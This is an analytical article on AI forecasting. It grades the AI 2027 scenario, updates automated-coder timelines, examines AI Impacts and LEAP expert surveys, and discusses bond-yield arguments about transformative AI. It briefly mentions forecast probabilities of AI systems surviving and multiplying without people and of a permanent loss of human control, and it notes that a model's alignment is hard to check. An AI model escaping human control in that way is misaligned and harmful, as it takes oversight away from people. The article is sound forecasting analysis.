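The near-perfect RE-Bench forecast was partly luck, because the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. The tasks have different ceilings, from 1.25 to 2.53, so an average over five can differ from an average over seven even for the same model. The score also came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. Testing every leading model on all seven tasks could have shown that the forecast was too low.

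The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because it pooled two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The pooled median almost exactly matched the outcome. OSWorld scores from before and after July 2025 are hard to compare because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks that month.

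### Good benchmark forecasts, poor forecasts of effects

Even with these flaws, the forecasters were much closer on benchmarks than on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Their two large errors on those effects were to predict about half the revenue that the companies reached and more than three times the actual public concern. A general belief that AI would matter more, or less, than people think can't explain both errors.

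Poor data probably explains part of it. Benchmarks have published scores and visible trends, but revenue figures were available for only a few companies, and the polling figure was 0.6%, which would be six people in a poll of 1,000. Most participants seem to have picked a round number such as 1% or 2%, and some of those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses to alarm the public.

Skilled forecasters underestimated revenue too. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, finished third in the survey. Reviewing her answers in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark but predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models are becoming impressive as fast as optimists predict, but that their usefulness is growing only at the rate sceptics predict. The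 revenue figures are evidence against his argument, because even this unusually optimistic group underestimated revenue.

Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 or earlier were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later. The first group's mean score was −0.014 and the second's was +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

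In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland writes that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that the group's median date of 2030 is on track. The tie between the two camps is a good reason not to draw that conclusion. Someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think human-level AI is decades away because they doubt that benchmark scores translate into the ability to do real jobs, and one year of scores isn't enough to settle that disagreement.

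Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he had considerable influence over these results. He kept his own entry anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

### Turning a story into numbers

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligent AI during 2027. The authors included numbers and dates so that readers could check the forecast. For example, AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the leading company would earn $18 billion in annualised revenue by the end of that year.

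A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 11%. Lifland, a co-author, accepts this drawback in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The group chose to be detailed because vague claims are more often true but less useful, and it tried to make the scenario as plausible as possible at that level of detail. The group has since added that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later. Someone who reads the title as a median forecast will judge them too harshly if AGI doesn't arrive in 2027.

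To measure how reality compares, the authors estimate a pace of progress for each number. One can write it as

$$\text{pace}=\frac{\text{months the scenario takes to reach today's real value}}{\text{months that have really passed}}$$

In AI 2027, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, between two and three months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication. The scenario's authors put the actual pace on this measure at 44% of the scenario's.

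The scenario's rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, which would move the takeoff to December 2027. This assumes that the pace stays constant. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the start to mid-2028.

### How the authors graded themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group revised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and to 70–90% in August. By the calculation above, the August range implies that the takeoff would start between March and October 2027.

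The result depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue, then across the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions directly gives a higher result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The authors chose the method that gave the lower result, which suggests that they weren't simply trying to look accurate.

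The choice of graph and test score affects the scenario's measured accuracy just as much. The AI 2027 team had published a graph of METR's time horizon that contained an error. Progress in the 80% horizon was 66% as fast as that graph predicted, but 104% as fast as a corrected version predicted. The team had also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points from 72% by mid-2025. It recorded a rise of only 2.5 points, to the 74.5% scored by Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, gives the same model a score of 80% and calls the prediction "remarkably close". The two scores probably come from tests with different amounts of computing power.

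In August, the AI Futures Project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions from the calculation because they were old. That removed the disappointing SWE-bench result and several good computing results, so some of the apparent acceleration since February may come from the change in which predictions the project counted. The project also named public concern as its biggest error and wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, which is a fair question, but one forecasters are more likely to ask about measures that went against them.

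The most important number in the scenario, AI software R&D uplift, is also the hardest to observe. It is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's research on AI software. A critic at Second Thoughts argued that the overall figure of 65% was misleading because the figure for uplift was just 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. For example, they might first have thought that uplift was 1.3 in April 2025 and would reach 1.5 by December, but now think it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The gain would match their prediction, but measured from the original starting point there would be no progress. Their reply explains the low figure, but it also means that they had overestimated how useful AI already was when they wrote the scenario.

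According to Naam, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario implies. Grading the scenario on such tasks would have given a slower pace of progress than grading it on METR's tasks.

AI 2027's qualitative predictions have a mixed record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* rates most of those about 2025 as on schedule, but notes that some were already true when the scenario was published. The scenario had the leading US company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the grading found a lead of two months at most. The scenario also predicted that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a priority, which doesn't seem to have happened. Claims about whether a model shares its developers' goals may be impossible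 to grade. One reader of the grading objected that nobody can check that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

All of these grades cover the part of the scenario before the takeoff. Someone who expects AI progress to stay gradual could have predicted similar revenue and benchmark scores for 2025 and 2026, so a good match gives only limited support to the claim that superintelligence follows within a year.

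### Dates for an automated coder

The AI 2027 team also publishes ordinary forecasts with medians and ranges. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) give these medians, with the middle 80% of the probability in brackets where available.

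| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

Since August, these forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or the AI companies slow development, a missed date won't count against the forecasters, and the forecasts will be harder to score.

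One of the methods behind the August dates is simple enough to follow by hand. Let $u$ be coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If the excess $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait for an automated coder is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{u_{\text{AC}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 now and will be 20 once the automated coder exists, and that its excess over 1 doubles every 5 months. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

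The estimate of current uplift is the weak point. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4 times, and using that figure brings the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Using 1.2 pushes the date back to May 2029.

Kokotajlo found it encouraging that methods based on uplift, revenue and the time horizon gave similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their views.

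### The November revision

Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply revised the earlier view. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The update concludes that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

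In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They think the model was wrong and are looking for the reason.

All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system could presumably also replace the company's programmers, so the August dates for an automated coder are out of date. This implies that Lifland's median has moved at least two years earlier. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

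The authors name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change, but its estimate is very uncertain. If the true speedup is 1.3 times and AI causes 80% of it, AI's own contribution is only about 1.2 times. Outsiders also can't fully check the work because, as the blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. He thinks the report should have surprised people less than it did. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

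### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The survey closed on January 25. AI Digest doesn't seem to have published the combined forecasts yet, and the outcomes won't be known until after the year ends.

Cotra published her own forecasts on January 14.

| Measure at the end of 2026 | Value in January | Median | 20th to 80th percentile |
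|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 to $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in points | +4.4 | +4 | −10 to +8 |

The first forecast soon looked too low. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure a horizon that long.

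She had paired the numbers with ten concrete tasks. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing each of the first five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In mid-August she reviewed the tasks with help from two AI models.

| Area | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
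| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

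Cotra concluded in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count supports her only if it includes two doubtful cases, the visual novel and the maths paper. Her probabilities imply five successes by December, four from the first group and one from the second. About 60% of the forecast period had passed, so an even spread would have produced three by that point. There were four with the doubtful cases and two without them. AI agents had proved new mathematical results, but several people doubted that the agents could explain them well enough to write the paper themselves.

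She also gave small probabilities to four extreme events in 2026: 10% to the near-complete automation of AI research, 5% to an AI better than the top human expert in every field, 2.5% to AI systems that could survive and multiply without people, and 0.5% to a permanent loss of human control. If none of these happens, her average Brier score on them will be about 0.003, compared with zero for someone who had called all four impossible. That difference is far too small to show whether her 10% was too high.

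## Surveys of AI experts

AI Digest's forecasters volunteered, whereas AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists everyone who has published at certain leading conferences and persuades as many of them as it can to answer its questions. It did this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has put new questions to the same panel of experts about once a month since the summer of 2025.

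### Who answers AI Impacts' questions

The first survey went to 1,634 people who had published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 of them (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023 AI Impacts widened the list to six conferences and journals and contacted around 20,000 people. It received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate according to its *FAQ*.

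AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest edition of its survey and received 2,052 responses (10%), according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who reply think like the people who don't. AI Impacts takes several steps to make that more likely. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it pays respondents and sends many reminders. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject don't dominate the sample.

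These checks can't show what the majority who didn't reply would have said. If respondents typically expect human-level AI in 2047, the survey data look the same whether the rest would typically say 2047 or 2060. Some evidence suggests that the survey's dates may be too late. People who did their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023 and expected advanced AI sooner, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences on AI Impacts' list. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, their under-representation also makes the survey's dates too late.

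### How the answers become one date

The survey's best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without disruption. Half of the respondents give the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half give the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

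AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which supplies a probability for every other year, and then averages the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives to HLMI by year $t$, the combined forecast is

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

and the headline date is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ reaches 50%.

The headline date can differ a good deal from what most respondents believe. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and two others give it a 30% chance. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2040, though two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

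Averaging the years themselves would be much worse. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the raw answers from 2023. Among people who gave a number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median was 20 and the mean was 1,310, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

He also criticized the fitted curves. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't pass through all three of a person's answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. That badly misstates the respondent's view, though using a more flexible curve barely changes the combined date.

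### Dates from four editions

The table shows when the combined forecast reaches 50%. The last column comes from a second question, about when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Responses analysed | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
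| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date given here for the 2022 survey comes from a preliminary report, Grace (2022), *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the next survey, implies that the 2022 survey's date was 2060.

All three revisions moved the HLMI date earlier. If each group of researchers had made full use of the evidence, the next revision should have been about as likely to move the date later as earlier, and three earlier dates in a row would happen about one time in eight. This is only weak evidence that researchers keep expecting too little progress, because the date for occupations moved back by 26 years between 2016 and 2022 before it started to get earlier.

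The largest shift in the HLMI date, 12 years, came in 2023, when AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six. The wider pool could explain part of the shift. But new respondents gave similar answers to the old ones on extinction risk, and ChatGPT's release between the two surveys could alone have led many researchers to change their minds.

The forecast of 2042 was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The date in the 2024 survey was five years earlier than in the 2023 survey, so researchers would probably give an even earlier one now.

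*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a different team's 2019 survey of 296 researchers from NeurIPS and ICML. It defines human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks, which is easier than performing every task. Yet respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060, almost the same date that AI Impacts found for its harder target in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. Perhaps respondents were reacting to the general idea of human-level AI and paid little attention to the exact definition.

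### How wording changes the answer

In the latest survey, the date for every occupation is 56 years later than the date for every task. This is hard to make sense of, because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

In 2023 AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of researcher. AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. "Every occupation" may make people think of judges, priests and nursery teachers, and they may answer whether society would accept a machine in those jobs, when the question is only whether someone could build one.

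Asking for a year and asking for a probability also give different results. Adamczewski reports these median answers for 2023:

| Question | Time until a 50% chance | Chance within a set time |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

Researchers asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving gave 2043, while the answers of those asked for the probability of HLMI by given years put that date at 2063. The headline date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

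Question wording also affects forecasts of much simpler milestones. When asked for the chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. But when others were asked for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% said 2043 or sooner. People without a firm view may choose a comfortable number, such as 50% in the first version and 20 years in the second, which leads to different forecasts.

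Adamczewski found that the HLMI date gets far more coverage than the one for occupations, so he thinks the public has seen only one side of the results. He combines both questions and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is unsure whether the median is the better method here, and anyone who thinks one of the questions is badly worded has no reason to give it half the weight. More importantly, he shows how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it a chance above 60%. With opinion so divided, any single date is a poor summary of what researchers expect.

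The survey's answers on extinction look much steadier. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four ways, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. People tend to choose these round numbers for a small but serious risk, so rounding may explain some of the agreement. The median on AI Impacts' general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, which is a move from one of these round numbers to the next.

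### How the 2016 milestones turned out

HLMI forecasts can't yet be used to test the surveys. In 2016 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. It did not arrive, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, but this is almost no evidence about whether 2061 was a sensible date.

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel or winning a particular video game. Levermore (2023) checked which of them AI had reached by 1 March 2023. By his count, the experts had expected AI to reach nine by then, and it had reached ten. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). The score would have been 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner.

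So the researchers had the overall pace about right, at least for the first seven years. It is less clear that they knew which milestones would come first. If Levermore scored all 32 milestones and ten had happened, someone who gave each a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew in 2016 that the rate would be 31%, so the experts deserve credit for coming close, but their score is little evidence that they could tell which milestones were more likely.

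Levermore had to make some subjective judgements. He first calculated a score of 0.19, then raised it after changing his mind about two milestones, one of them on the game *StarCraft*. He could also count only public achievements, so he may have missed milestones that AI companies reached but didn't announce.

His check ended the month OpenAI released GPT-4, so it leaves out the years in which other forecasters most clearly underestimated AI. The experts had expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, a period that ended in 2026. A new count of the milestones reached would test their forecasts far better.

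Respondents to the 2023 survey also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents in 2026 could probably build the website and fine-tune the model, which would make the researchers' dates for those tasks somewhat late.

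### A panel that keeps answering

When the forecast date changes between its surveys, AI Impacts can't fully tell how much of the change comes from researchers changing their minds and how much from different researchers replying. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its experts are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions, and calls each round of the survey a wave.

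The first question the panel survey repeated was how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists answer on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 in the first wave, in the summer of 2025, to 8.06 in the eighth, in April and May 2026. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. The averages include only people who answered both times, so newcomers didn't cause the change. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

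Panelists also write down their reasons, which helps when two people reach similar numbers for different reasons. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. Some panelists thought that high valuations and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble. Others argued that AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. If valuations crash in 2028, readers will be able to use the written reasons to identify who predicted it, which they couldn't do from the median alone.

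The panel's medians hide large disagreements, as AI Impacts' dates do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30% or less.

### What "AGI by 2050" means in LEAP

In the eighth wave the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

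- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the institute's write-up defines the target differently, as beating the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher standard on each task than the 90th percentile but allows more exceptions, so AI could meet one definition years before the other.

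The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

It would be wrong to report this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050". The year is a conditional median, which leaves out the cases in which panelists never agree, or agree only after 2100. To put them back, multiply by the chance that the event happens at all:

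$$P(\text{by year }t)=P(\text{before 2100})\times P(\text{by year }t\mid\text{before 2100})$$

| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Drawing a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. This is approximate because it combines the median answers to two separate questions, and the median respondent may not be the same person for both.

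A conditional median can even make a sceptic look like an optimist. A panelist might give AGI only a 20% chance this century because she thinks current methods will either succeed soon or fail for good. Her conditional median could then be 2035, one of the earliest dates on the panel, even though her probability would be one of the lowest.

LEAP's date of 2057 is later than AI Impacts' 2042 for HLMI, even though HLMI is the harder target because it includes physical work and allows no exceptions. Several differences could explain this. AI Impacts asks what machines could do if science continues undisturbed, while LEAP requires a product that is on sale and that a majority accepts. LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who build the systems. Finally, LEAP's definition mentions both occupations and tasks. AI Impacts' date is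 2042 when the question is about tasks and 2098 when it is about occupations, so a question that combines them might produce a date in between.

### Letting the panel decide

Many people will vote to resolve the AGI question, whereas the tournament's question on AGI depends on one philosopher's opinion.

But a vote measures opinion about AI as well as what AI can do. If a system meets the definition in 2045 and the panel takes three years to accept it, the answer is 2048. Excitement about a new product could also win over a majority before any system meets the definition, which would make the answer too early. The institute must also keep the panel going for decades, and today's forecasters have to guess what standards its new members will apply. Panelists who predicted a late date would also have a small reason to vote "not yet".

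An earlier LEAP question of this kind caused a dispute in 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, beats any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

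A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the announcement misreported the experts' answers, because they had judged which of the three scenarios would best match reality. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will do everything on the rapid list by 2030. She could still think there is a 23% chance that the world will end up closer to "rapid" than to "moderate", for example because AI transforms research and programming without curing any disease. She would answer 23%, and the announcement would report that as a 23% chance of new cancer cures. The institute accepted this point and promised to correct the report.

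The critic also suspected, with less certainty, that the answers weren't probabilities. If forecasters were asked what share of the panel will choose each scenario, an answer of 23% can mean different things. One forecaster may be sure that 23% of panelists will pick "rapid", in which case it has no chance of winning the vote. Another may see a 23% chance that the whole panel picks it. The AGI question in the eighth wave is clearer, because forecasters give the probability that a vote passes a stated threshold.

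### Experts, the public and company leaders

Portfolio reports that LEAP's experts expected more progress than the public in 71% of the forecasts. For instance, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

The median expert expects much less than the heads of the leading AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* provides one rough comparison. It asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman has agreed with a prediction that billion-dollar companies run by two or three people would appear within about two and a half years. Both could be right, since his threshold is ten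 times lower, but their outlooks clearly differ.

Company leaders know more about unreleased models than most panelists, but they also have products to sell and investors to reassure. The panel has less reason to exaggerate, though early results suggest that its experts have underestimated progress, at least on benchmarks.

### The first results

In the fourth wave of its expert survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and in its write-up of the results the institute noted that GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Later results cannot lower the best score, so the median prediction for 2026 was too low.

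However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. When the experts were asked, the best models had solved one problem each. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The reader added that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, which makes the increase to five look smaller. That is a fair point about how far AI had advanced, but the forecast was about the best single model, whose score rose from one problem to five. With so few problems and new sets appearing over time, luck alone will sometimes produce a high score, and forecasters should have allowed for that.

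The second early result concerns METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other two.

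The horizon has to double about every seven months to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December. That is the pace METR originally reported for the years since 2019, but progress had since sped up. A doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. The typical expert seems to have extended the old trend or expected progress to slow again.

The longer forecast supports the second explanation. The experts' median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 takes only one and a quarter doublings, or one every 39 months. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which implies a doubling about every 20 months. Although these medians come from separate questions, a gap this large means that the typical panelist expected progress on software tasks to slow abruptly after 2026. If the horizon instead keeps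 doubling every seven months from the Mythos result, it will pass eight hours in early 2027.

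## Bond yields and what they imply about AI

Bond yields are an implicit forecast, because the return investors demand on a thirty-year loan depends partly on what they expect the world to be like when the borrower repays it. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures. When more people want to lend, bond prices rise and yields fall. The real yield is the yield after inflation. In the United States, investors can see it directly in Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

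In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that real yields show whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did. If investors expected it soon, long-term real yields would be much higher than they were.

### The argument and its formula

The argument has four premises:

- Transformative AI would cause either very fast economic growth or human extinction.
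- People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save.
- When people save less, borrowers must offer higher real interest rates.
- Investors see what is coming and trade on it.

The argument is attractive partly because good and bad outcomes push interest rates in the same direction, which isn't true of share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth could raise or lower their price, because higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

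Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper that grew out of the post, gives a formula that one can write as

$$r=d+cg-\frac{c^2s^2}{2}+h$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate and

- $d$ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later;
- $c$ is risk aversion, which sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer (if consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when $c=1$ and a quarter as much when $c=2$);
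- $g$ is the expected yearly growth of consumption;
- $s$ is the uncertainty about that growth, as a standard deviation;
- $h$ is the yearly risk of extinction, which the paper counts as part of impatience.

The formula describes a lender who is indifferent between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year. Lending returns $e^r$ dollars, which the lender discounts by $e^{-d}$ for impatience and by $e^{-h}$ for the chance that nobody will be alive to spend them. If consumption grows by a factor $G$, an extra dollar next year is worth $G^{-c}$ times what it is worth today. The lender is indifferent when

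$$1=e^{r-d-h}\,E[G^{-c}]$$

If the logarithm of $G$ follows a bell curve with mean $g$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected value of $G^{-c}$ is $e^{-cg+c^2s^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives the formula.

The table shows what happens when expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, with impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1.

| Scenario | Growth | Uncertainty | Extinction risk per year | Real interest rate |
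|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 2% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Fast growth | 10% | 2% | 0 | 11.0% |
| Ordinary growth, high extinction risk | 2% | 2% | 8% | 11.0% |
| Fast but very uncertain growth | 10% | 40% | 0 | 3.0% |

With risk aversion of 2, the same rise in growth takes the interest rate from 4.9% to 20.9%.

Few investors would be sure of 10% growth, and doubt about whether it will come greatly weakens its effect on interest rates. Suppose they see a 20% chance that growth will average 10% for the next thirty years and an 80% chance that it will stay at 2%. The thirty-year rate rises by only about 0.7 points, even though expected growth rises by 1.6 points, to 3.6%. Lenders care most about the outcomes in which they will need the money, which are the ones with slow growth. A 20% chance of extinction within thirty years would also add about 0.7 points.

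### Late arrival or mispriced bonds

The British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond in the autumn of 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%, and the American thirty-year real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues built a model to estimate what yields should have been. In the model, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. Without it, growth stays at 1.8% and the real rate is 2.8%.

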